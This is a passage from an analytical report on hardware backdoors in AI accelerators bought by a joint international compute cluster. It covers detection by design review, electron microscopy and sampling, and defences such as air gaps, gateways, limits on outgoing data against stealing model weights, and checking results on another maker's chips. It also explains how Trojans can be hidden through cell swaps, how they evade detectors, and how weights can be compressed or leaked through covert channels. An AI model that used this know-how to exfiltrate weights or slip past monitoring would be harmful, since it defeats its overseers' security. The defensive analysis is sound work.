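Hardware can also be altered in transit, without the manufacturer's help. An NSA document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and network equipment, installed surveillance devices and sent the packages on to the buyers. Cisco, whose equipment appears in a photograph from the document, protested to President Obama. It later shipped some sensitive orders to addresses unconnected to the customers to make them harder to intercept. Any state that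 the accelerators pass through could try the same, not only the supplier states.

The best-known allegation about hardware is much weaker. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it in unusual detail. American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious parts. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version with more sources in 2021. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, so the central claim deserves little weight.

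### Why there are almost no confirmed cases in silicon

None of these cases involves a Trojan in the silicon itself. Becker and colleagues noted in 2014 that nobody had reported one in practice, and ten years later Takshashila found a striking lack of publicly confirmed cases. China's accusation about Nvidia's H20 came with no technical evidence. The closest example is the ProASIC3, a chip sold for military use. In 2012, two British researchers announced that they had found a secret access key in it. Microsemi, the manufacturer, described it as an internal test function and denied that it was there to bypass customers' security.

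Takshashila offers four explanations for why there are so few confirmed cases. Good backdoors are extremely hard to detect, the risk for the attacker is high compared with the gain, an attacker can disguise a backdoor as an accident, and the hardware industry is reluctant to disclose such flaws. Only the high risk is a reason to think silicon Trojans are actually rare. The other three would keep the number of confirmed cases low even if there were many Trojans.

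The evidential value of the silence depends on how likely people were to find a Trojan if there was one. Suppose that before looking at the record, someone puts the chance that a certain supplier has hidden Trojans at p. If d is now the chance that the public would have learned of them, the probability after hearing nothing is

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

With p at 20% and d at 90%, the probability falls to 2.4%. With d at only 10%, it is still 18.4%. The lower value of d seems more realistic for silicon, because inspecting a modern chip in enough detail is expensive and destroys it, so few people try. Crypto AG's secret was not fully disclosed until 50 years after the purchase, even though more than a hundred governments had the product. The details came from documents, not from a customer who had taken a machine apart.

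Firmware is much easier to examine, and researchers have reported suspicious functions in it. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* describes three backdoor-like implants.

The known cases also suggest another explanation for the lack of confirmed hardware Trojans. Intelligence agencies got what they wanted by weakening ciphers, influencing a standard and opening parcels, all of which are cheaper than altering silicon and easier to aim at one customer. A foundry that put a Trojan into every accelerator would risk its whole business whenever a customer or university inspected one. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence that states have usually had better options, though only weak evidence that nobody has ever made such a Trojan. A joint cluster could make a Trojan more attractive, because it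 would be an extremely valuable target with a known address and a single large order of chips.

### Ordinary bugs as backdoors

A supplier could also plant a flaw that looks like a mistake. If someone finds it, the company apologises and releases a fix. Outsiders often cannot tell a planted flaw from an accidental one. *Hidden backdoor in Tenda routers goes unpatched as company ignores warnings* (Uko, 2026) describes router firmware that lets people log in as an administrator without a password. The article uses both "backdoor" and "vulnerability" for the flaw, and either word fits what researchers could observe.

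Accidental flaws can be as serious. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a mistake in open-source code that most hardware makers use for the firmware that starts a computer. The flaw lets an attacker run code on a machine while it loads its operating system over the network, as companies routinely do when setting up many servers at once. In a laboratory test, Google's researchers used it to start an unapproved operating system even though the signature check was on. The attacker must be able to reach the machine during this process and know its firmware version. A host state or a server assembler could meet both conditions more easily than a stranger.

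The mistake dated from 2008, and the software package that contained it had lacked a designated maintainer since 2023. Google's AI found it in May 2026 and Anthropic's found it independently in September, but the project did not publish its warning until 22 October. By December, some server makers had still not delivered the fix. Nobody has suggested that the flaw was deliberate. If it had been, those who planted it could have used it for 18 years and then claimed it was an accident.

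Servers have many other flaws. In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new ones in the management chips of servers from Supermicro, Dell, HPE and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

AI has made such flaws much cheaper to find and use. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network that the institute had deliberately built with no way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a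 head start. A well-guarded cluster would be harder to break into, but a government could afford thousands of attempts.

The models also do well on real products. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for its predecessor. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

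Defenders can use the same models, but finding a flaw is faster than fixing it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629 of the flaws, or about 12%.

A state that wants to get into a joint cluster may therefore not need to plant a flaw. An accidental one costs little to find, leaves no evidence of sabotage and can be used by countries that make no chips. But an attacker can rely more on a planted flaw, and a Trojan in silicon survives every software update. A supplier would also be better at finding accidental flaws in its own products, because its engineers can give an AI model source code and circuit designs that outsiders lack. The supplier also decides how soon the other members receive a fix.

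## Can the other members find a backdoor?

The members of a joint cluster could look for a backdoor before trusting the chips with anything important. They could read the design, test the finished chips, or destroy a few and photograph the circuits inside. Their chance of finding a backdoor depends largely on who planted it.

| Method | Backdoor in the design | Backdoor added by the foundry | Does the chip survive? |
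|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Visible to a careful reader | Invisible | Yes |
| Functional tests | Visible only if the trigger goes off | Visible only if the trigger goes off | Yes |
| Power and timing measurements | Usually invisible | Visible if it is large enough | Yes |
| Electron microscopy | Invisible | Mostly visible, with some exceptions | No |
| X-ray imaging | Invisible | Visible in tiny samples so far | In principle |

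### Reading the design

Reviewers can read the code that describes an accelerator much as they would a program. They would look for circuits with no stated purpose, undocumented commands, and connections between parts that should be separate. Accelerators repeat the same circuits many times, so there is less to review than one might expect from the number of transistors. The full design of Nvidia's H100, for example, contains 144 copies of one processing unit.

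A weakness can also hide in a design choice that looks harmless, like the choice of the two points in Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that countries which distrust one another should review designs together and make the designers justify each choice. A choice with a hidden motive would then be hard to defend against the alternatives. They doubt that ordinary commercial chips would pass such a review, because chip makers cut back on security testing to release new products quickly.

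Even a perfect review of the design code covers only what the designer sends to the foundry, so it will not reveal a Trojan that someone adds at the foundry.

### Testing finished chips

A functional test feeds inputs into a chip and compares the outputs with those of a chip known to be clean, or with a simulation of the design. It finds a Trojan only if one of the inputs happens to set off the trigger.

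Other tests measure how much power the chip draws, how fast signals travel through it or what radiation it gives off. These can reveal a Trojan that hasn't been triggered yet, because the extra circuitry uses a little power and slightly slows some signals. But these measurements also vary between clean chips of the same design, and that variation can hide a Trojan as small as A2. If every chip in the delivery has the same Trojan, the testers also have no clean chip for comparison.

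Developers of both kinds of test have reported finding 79% to 97% of Trojans. In *ATTRITION*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) note that these figures come from Trojans placed at random in circuits of no more than about 25,000 logic gates. They trained a program to choose better hiding places, and its Trojans evaded all eight detection methods they tried. Against the best functional tests, these Trojans escaped detection 47 times as often as randomly placed ones.

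These tests are still worth running because they are cheap and leave the chip intact. They can catch crude Trojans, but a clean result is weak evidence that a chip has none.

### Photographing the circuit

Electron microscopy shows the circuit, so inspectors can look for a backdoor without activating it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested this on four real chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. Part of the team prepared ten small changes per chip, and the rest had to find them without being told where they were.

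Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how the team simulated a hardware Trojan. Nobody can rewire a finished chip, so Moos, who had designed the chips himself, edited the design files after the foundry had delivered the chips. The chip and the file then differed in ten places, which gave the inspectors the same task as a real Trojan would.

The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers use to build most of a chip. Each does one simple operation, such as combining two signals. On each chip, four changes looked like extra cells where the file showed only filler, and six looked like one working cell swapped for another.

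The inspectors milled away the back of each chip, dissolved the remaining silicon and took several thousand pictures of the lowest layer. Software joined the pictures, lined them up with the design file and cropped out an image of every cell. Tiny metal contacts, called vias, appear as bright dots, so dots in a filler area indicate an added cell. To find swapped cells, the software compared each cell with another that had the same label in the file.

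| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were swapped cells on the 28 nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. The inspectors also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by hand. Dust and debris caused some of them. On the 28 nanometre chip, one speck could cover a whole row of cells.

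An accelerator would take far longer to examine. The examined part of the 28 nanometre chip covered just under one square millimetre, whereas an H100 covers 814. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100, and the H100's smaller cells would require sharper pictures, which take longer. A joint laboratory could run many microscopes or buy faster ones built for imaging chips. It could also concentrate on sensitive areas such as the random number generator, though an attacker who knew which areas it checked would put the backdoor elsewhere. A small security chip of ten square millimetres would take one microscope about 16 days at the same speed.

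### Cells that look the same

The misses in Puschner and colleagues' study might have come from blurry pictures, which better equipment could fix, or from cells that really look alike. Dorschel and colleagues used the same pictures to find out which. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell into one clean pattern of contacts, then scored how well the patterns of different types matched, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

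These patterns also gave them a better way to find swapped cells. Their software checks whether a cell fits some other type better than the type named in the design file. It found all 24 swaps, including the three that the original team had missed. False alarms about swaps fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres and from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, because bright blemishes in those pictures resembled contacts.

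The same comparison showed that some swaps would escape any inspection based on contacts. Five pairs of cells with different functions had identical contact patterns at 28 nanometres, as did one pair at 40 and one at 90. Most of the closest matches had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 on unchanged. The perfect score on the older data was partly luck, because the original team picked its swaps at random and happened not to use these pairs.

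A careful attacker would use cell swaps. The backdoor that Dorschel and colleagues designed for the Ibex processor needed three swapped cells in a 65 nanometre version and two in a 28 nanometre version. Once the cells are swapped, the circuit that decides whether a program may perform a restricted operation always allows it. The swaps do not move any wires. The team produced complete layouts and confirmed the effect in simulation, but did not manufacture the chips.

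This backdoor has no trigger, so a simple functional test could expose it by having an ordinary program attempt something forbidden. Adding a trigger would hide it from such tests but would require swapping many more cells, which would make it easier to find with microscopy. Microscopy and functional tests therefore work better together than alone.

Dorschel and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to leave the look-alike cells out of the design and use other cells to do the same work. At 28 nanometres, banning the nine cell types in the five identical pairs made their processor 0.013% larger and raised its power use by 0.022%. An attacker at the foundry could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. A joint project should insist on this remedy, since the increases in size and power use are so small. It would have to do so before the designer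 finishes the chip, which is difficult for a customer buying a standard product.

The ban does not stop Trojans that alter only the doping. Some microscope techniques can make doping visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to apply evenly across a whole chip.

Today's accelerators use 5 and 3 nanometre processes, which are much finer than any in either study. Dorschel and colleagues predict that more cell types will look alike as cells shrink. The average similarity between cell types was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. The prediction is uncertain because the data show only one increase and transistors have changed shape since then. Commercial laboratories such as TechInsights already photograph parts of the latest chips, but studying a few areas is much easier than checking every cell. Some of the newest processes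 also put power wiring on the back of the chip, the side these inspectors looked through. The detection rates from 2023 may therefore not hold for the members' own chips.

### Looking without destroying

Microscopy destroys the chip, so the members could not use it on the accelerators they intend to run. X-rays could in theory image a chip without destroying it. The sharpest images need a synchrotron, a stadium-sized ring that produces very intense X-rays. In 2024, a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of about 4 nanometres, fine enough for modern circuits, but the team had cut its sample from a chip, and the sample was only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide.

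Infrared imaging is far cheaper. Infrared light passes through silicon, so a camera can look into a chip from the back, but anything much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre is blurred. The image can show whether the large blocks of a chip are in the right places, but not whether a cell has been swapped. Ordinary X-ray machines, which factories use to inspect soldering, can show an extra component on a server board. The members could apply both methods to every machine they receive.

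### How many chips to inspect

Because microscopy destroys chips, the members would inspect only a sample. If they inspect a fraction p of the chips, and n chips in the delivery carry a Trojan, the chance that they examine at least one of those is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one chip in a thousand. If 1,000 chips are altered, inspectors have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. (This number appears in a footnote in their report, mislabelled as the chance of examining none.) If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, p is in effect halved and the chance of discovery falls to 39%.

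| Altered chips | Chance of examining at least one | Chance of discovery if inspectors recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker wants. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device, which inspectors would almost certainly miss. To stop the whole cluster, an attacker would have to alter many more chips, since engineers can remove a few faulty ones.

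The last column assumes that inspectors have an independent 50% chance of finding the Trojan on each altered chip they examine, as they might if dust hid it on half of the samples. Suppose instead that all the altered chips have the same Trojan and there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' method cannot detect it. With 1,000 altered chips, the chance of discovery is then half of 63%, or about 32%, and no number of samples can raise it above 50%.

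A Trojan added at the foundry is more likely to be in every chip than in only a few. A foundry prints every chip of a design from the same set of masks, which costs millions of dollars at a leading process, and altering only some of the chips would normally take a second set. The members would therefore do better to examine the silicon of a handful of chips as closely as possible than to examine hundreds quickly. With boards and packages, they would do better to check many quickly, because someone who intercepts a shipment can alter just a few servers.

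The members should also choose the samples themselves after delivery, so that the supplier can't set aside clean ones. Aarne and Petrie would go further for a special security chip by putting inspectors from each bloc of countries inside the factory, along with cameras and machines that need joint permission to print a different design. TSMC would have strong reasons to refuse this monitoring on its main production lines, because it makes chips for competing customers.

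### Who holds the reference design?

An inspector with a photograph of a chip needs to compare it with the reference design, the trusted layout that shows which cell belongs in each place. The designer and the foundry have this design, but the other members do not.

The layout of a leading accelerator is among its designer's most valuable secrets. It also contains other companies' secrets, including the foundry's standard cells and the circuit blocks the designer has licensed. Nvidia therefore could not hand over the whole layout even if it wanted to, and US export rules might restrict what it could show foreign inspectors.

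Puschner and colleagues found a partial solution. They reduced the design files to the outline of each cell and an anonymous label before publishing their data as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. The labels show which cells should look alike but not what those cells do. This was enough for Dorschel and colleagues to find every swapped cell, so a supplier could give a joint laboratory a similar file.

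The stripped file would not fully protect the supplier's secrets, because the photographs reveal much of the circuit. The laboratory would need rules to stop the photographs from leaving the building, and the supplier would probably want its own staff there. The stripped file also contains no information about the wiring between cells.

It also matters who supplies the reference. If an American designer has put a backdoor into the layout, a chip made in Taiwan will contain the backdoor and still match the reference. Microscopy can thus help all the members check the foundry, but it can't help the other members check the United States. For that they need a design review and proof that the layout matches the code they reviewed. The United States, which has the most power over the project, would have to open its companies' most valuable files to the other members.

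### Checking the firmware

The members can copy the firmware and examine it as often as they like. They would ideally start with its source code, the version that programmers write and read. Since 2022, Nvidia has published the source code for part of its Linux driver, but not for the firmware that runs on the GPU.

Access to source code is not enough if nobody can show that the product runs that code. In 2010, a centre opened in Banbury, England, to examine equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei paid for it and British security officials oversaw its work. In 2018, its oversight board reported that the centre still could not confirm that the equipment contained the code it had reviewed. The board blamed Huawei's poor engineering, and British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects they found.

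Reproducible builds address this problem. The maker sets up its tools so that the same source code always produces an identical file. The members can then build the firmware themselves and compare its hash with the hash of the maker's version, leaving out the signature. A joint project could make this a condition of purchase, because the maker would have to do some extra work but would not have to give up its signing key.

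Reviewers can still overlook a flaw in the code they read. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws for every possible input, and AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), in a few weeks Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A separate program checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

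According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. They do not rule out other bugs. Code with a secret password that unlocks a chip could pass, because the program would accept the password and finish normally.

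To rule out a backdoor like that, the members would have to specify what the firmware may do, for example that it never runs code without a valid signature. AI can prove demanding properties of real software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used it to prove key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but anyone relying on them needs to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which a joint team could realistically review. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop speaking of "formally verified software" and always name the property someone has proved. A joint cluster's purchase contract should likewise name each property that the supplier claims is proved.

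Both projects worked on compiled code, the form that a processor runs. As Keles explains, this removes the need to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into that form. The members could check a proof against the exact firmware file their chips load. They would need a new proof for each update, but AI could probably adapt most of the old one.

All these proofs assume that the processor behaves as its written description says. The A2 Trojan breaks that assumption by giving a program full control even though none of its instructions should allow it. The proof would still hold for the processor described, but not for the one in the cluster. Engineers can also prove properties of a circuit design, which would help with a design review, but such a proof can't show that the foundry built the chip to that design.

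Proven firmware would still make a backdoor harder to plant, because an American designer could no longer add one through an update and would have to build it into the silicon before delivery.

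## Can a cluster run safely on chips its owners do not trust?

Even if the members cannot be sure of finding a backdoor, they can run the cluster in a way that makes one less useful. A spy has to get data out of the building, and a saboteur usually has to send a trigger to the chips. The members can obstruct both without knowing what is inside the chips, because they control the cables, the software and the choice of jobs.

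Much of the relevant research addresses a harder problem, in which rivals such as the United States and China want to check each other's AI data centres but neither trusts the other's hardware. A joint cluster could use many of the same methods.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from outside networks | Theft over the network, triggers from outside | Timers, triggers in jobs or data that members load |
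| Gateway from a different member | Disguised messages to and from the accelerators | Data hidden in legitimate replies |
| Limit on outgoing data | Quick theft of a whole model | Theft of keys and other small secrets |
| Joint review of firmware | Backdoors in updates | Backdoors in the silicon |
| Random assignment of chips | Aiming a few altered chips at one site or job | A Trojan in every chip |
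| Recomputation on another maker's hardware | Wrong results | Shutdowns and slowdowns |

### Isolation and gateways

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, with no network connection between the cluster and the outside world. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) suggests that couriers could bring in encrypted files and deliver the decryption keys separately. With an air gap, a Trojan cannot send a stolen model to its maker over the network, and the maker cannot trigger thousands of chips with one message. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two reasons for keeping untrusted monitoring devices offline.

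Even with the network cables removed, a chip can leak information through radio waves, sound or changes in its power use, and an employee can carry in a small transmitter. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that someone who measures a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it even when its security features are on.

An air gap suits training, which can run for months on data loaded at the start. A cluster that answers users' questions needs an outside connection, so all its traffic should pass through a gateway, a computer that checks and filters it. The gateway and the accelerators should come from different members, because a company that hid a Trojan in its accelerators could also build a gateway that lets the Trojan's messages through.

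The other members would then have to trust the gateway's builder. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of two or three gateways from different parties, each making its own record of the same traffic, so any difference would be obvious. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which processors from parties that distrust each other check each other's records. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables to each party's device. Cankaya explains in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together. It has no circuits in which to hide anything, and an inspector can check it with a microscope.

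A Trojan could also encode a secret in the timing of messages or in their headers, so the gateway should change both before forwarding messages. The gateway cannot block every trigger, because it has to let in users' requests, and any of these could contain one, as could a member's own job. Running each member's jobs on separate machines would at least limit how many chips a single trigger could reach.

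### The price of a slow line

A model is much larger than the replies it gives, so the members can slow down theft by limiting how much data leaves the cluster. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that caps outgoing traffic, because a physical cap works even if nobody notices the theft. A file of S bytes takes

t = 8S/b seconds

to leave over a line that carries b bits per second. One terabyte of model weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, so it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

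A thief could compress the weights first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per weight may be enough if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. A model with a trillion weights would then fill 125 gigabytes instead of a terabyte, and stealing it would take less than 12 days instead of 93.

The slower line also limits how many people the cluster can serve. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. The average reply is about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 2,400 bytes of text. A line of 1 megabit per second can carry 52 such replies a second, or 4.5 million a day. All the replies that pass through OpenRouter in a day would need about 74 megabits per second.

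| Outgoing line | Time to steal 1 terabyte | Time if compressed to 125 gigabytes | Average text replies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 4.5 billion |
| 74 megabits per second | 30 hours | 4 hours | 330 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | 4.5 million |

The slow line might be enough for the members' ministries and hospitals if they mainly exchanged text. It would be too slow for images or video, since a single 5-megabyte picture would take 40 seconds to send even with the whole line to itself. It would also prevent the two halves of Forethought's cluster from training one model together, because the sites would have to keep exchanging updates about as large as the model. To train together, the sites would need a fast cable between them, with encryption equipment that did not come from the accelerators' supplier.

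Text compresses better than model weights, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, so compressing replies would let the members set a stricter limit on outgoing data. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind the strictest limit and having it give very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request, and reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

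None of this protects small secrets such as encryption keys, which would leave in less than a millisecond even at 1 megabit per second.

### Firmware and random assignment

Isolation also stops a maker from installing firmware remotely. An update would arrive on a disk, and a joint team would examine it before anyone loaded it. An ordinary accelerator accepts any update signed by its maker, even one the team has not approved, so the members would also have to control who has access to the machines.

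Random assignment can help when a supplier has altered only some of the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody can steer a bad batch to a chosen target. The cluster's members could likewise assign chips to sites and jobs at random. If 1% of the chips contain a Trojan, a job on 8 random chips has a 92% chance of avoiding them all. The chance falls to 53% for 64 chips and is practically zero for 1,000. Random assignment could therefore protect small, sensitive jobs but not a large training run.

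### Checking the work on other hardware

The members could look for wrong results by repeating some of the work on chips from another manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest this as a way to detect backdoors whose creators have not coordinated. The chance of finding an error follows the same formula as for inspecting a sample of chips. If one result in a thousand is wrong, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one error, however many results the cluster produces. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 average requests would take about one hundred-thousandth of OpenRouter's daily computing. Random checks are much less likely to catch a single, well-chosen error. If a Trojan corrupts one of 10,000 segments of a training run, checking 100 segments has only a 1% chance of finding it.

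The other hardware also has to be independent of whoever might have planted the backdoor. Nvidia, AMD and Google are all American companies that use TSMC, so comparing their chips could expose one company's backdoor but might miss one that the US government had ordered from all three. An Intel processor from one of Intel's own factories would be a check on Taiwan but not on the United States, and the reverse is true of a Japanese-designed processor made by TSMC.

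Even untampered chips from different makers often give different results for the same calculation, because they round numbers differently. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 100, and does the same after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip and the software. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also reports that the units that multiply matrices in Nvidia GPUs round in undocumented ways that differ between generations.

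The differences start small but can grow. In a language model, a small difference may change which token comes next, and then the rest of the reply changes too. A checker can avoid this by feeding the original reply into the model and comparing the probabilities for each token. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues explain in *Hawkeye* (2026) that over a whole training run, the differences can add up to a model with different weights.

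One response is to accept small differences between the chips' outputs and look for suspicious patterns. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that such statistical checks will remain necessary where clusters use several types of GPU, but a Trojan could go undetected within the differences they allow. *EigenAI* (2026) instead requires every machine to use the same type of chip, which makes exact checks possible but gives up the independence that the members need.

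Cankaya found a way to keep both. He wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of four types of Nvidia GPU. In one test, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those of the real GPU. The program's inputs are the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among the chips and how many requests they processed together. The cluster can easily record all of this.

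Exact checks would also make it harder to leak data. Harack and colleagues warn that someone could hide stolen information in the last digits of numbers, where others would take it for noise. If the members can predict every digit, they can detect such a change in any output they check.

The program has so far reproduced only the results of Nvidia chips running a small model with 4 billion weights, and it does not cover training. Some training software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so the same chip may give a different result the second time. Developers can choose software that fixes the order, and Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully repeatable infrastructure. They suggest converting a finished model's weights to whole numbers before running it, because sums of whole numbers do not depend on the order. That should work across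 different makers' chips.

Another gap is that the program would copy any permanent fault in certain chip functions, because Cankaya built that part of it by recording what real Nvidia chips do with every possible input to those functions. The program could still reveal a Trojan that was not triggered during the recording.

### Two security processors from rival blocs

A FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a proposed device that enforces agreed rules on an accelerator. It has a security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favours putting this processor between the accelerator and the network, where it can check and block data without anyone having to trust the accelerator.

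The members would still have to trust whoever made the security processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make one to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device could lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor could not release forbidden data on its own, because the other would not give the same output. Other countries could trust the device as long as they did not expect the two blocs to collude.

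Aarne and Petrie think the project could survive a rise in overhead from, say, 5% to 10%. They also note that both blocs would have to trust the part that compares the outputs, and suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures from different blocs.

The larger drawback is that either bloc could stop the machine by making its own processor give a wrong output. An accidental wrong output would have the same effect. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found up to about 1 per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to about 30. At those rates, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with two security processors each would have between 2 and 53 mismatches a year from memory errors alone. A bloc that wanted to interrupt training could pass off a few deliberate mismatches as accidents.

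A third processor would help if the device continued whenever two of the three agreed.

| Rule | Who can stop the device? | Who can get a false output through? |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | Its maker | Its maker |
| Two processors, which must match | Either maker | Both makers together |
| Three processors, of which two must match | Any two makers | Any two makers |

Two processors protect the members better against theft, while three protect them better against sabotage by a single state, so the choice depends on which the members fear more.

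Cankaya would require full agreement where a stop does much less harm. Three small computers from separate supply chains would recheck samples of the work and release their finding only if all three agreed. A mismatch would delay the finding, but the cluster would keep running. A joint project should likewise require every processor to match only for rare, sensitive steps, such as releasing a copy of the model.

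### Can a slow chip check a fast one?

In 2016, Riad Wahby and colleagues proposed "verifiable ASICs" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one task). An untrusted factory makes a fast chip, which does a calculation and produces a mathematical proof that the result is correct. A slower chip from a trusted factory checks the proof. This is worthwhile only if producing and checking the proof takes fewer resources than doing the whole calculation on the trusted chip.

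Their design, Zebra, met this condition for some calculations, with a trusted chip made in a 350 nanometre process and an untrusted one made at 7 nanometres. The comparison left out the work of preparing for each kind of calculation, which the team included in a 2017 follow-up. Zebra suits regular calculations in exact arithmetic, whereas AI training rounds numbers throughout. The untrusted chip would also have to do far more work to produce the proof than to do the training itself. Proofs for language models have improved since then, but Cankaya still treats them as a backup plan until they mature.

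Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in AI, has a much cheaper check. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published it in the 1970s. If an untrusted chip reports that A × B = C, the checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, each test has at least a 50% chance of revealing it, so the chance that 20 tests all miss the error is less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, while one test takes about 6 × 10⁸, roughly 3,300 times fewer.

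The checker also has to read all three matrices. An H100 accelerator can do this multiplication in about two milliseconds, so the checker would have to read 300 gigabytes per second to keep up, which is too much for a simple, old chip. Checking one multiplication in a thousand would need only 0.3 gigabytes per second, so a trusted chip could check samples of AI training, but not all of it. Rounding is again a problem, because it would make the two sides of the equation differ slightly even if the accelerator worked correctly.

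Disarmament researchers have tried much older chips. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a device that uses radiation measurements to check whether a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. They built it around the 6502, the 1975 processor in the Apple II computer. Nobody in 1975 could have planned to deceive such an inspection, and the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope.

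The 6502 is far too slow for AI. It runs at about a million cycles per second and needs at least two cycles for an addition, so it would take more than 60 years to do as many additions as an H100 does operations in one second. Even on a 1-megabit-per-second line, it would have only eight cycles for each byte, barely enough to copy it and far too few to encrypt it. A vintage processor could compare two short hashes, but a newer chip would have to compute them. Cankaya says that after three decades, disarmament researchers have not managed to build mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips.

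### Timers and gradual slowdowns

A Trojan that counts clock cycles can trigger without a message from outside. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a 56-bit counter can run for about 16 months. If the Trojan loses its count when the power goes off, the members can defeat it by restarting the chips regularly, but this would not work if it stored the count in fuses.

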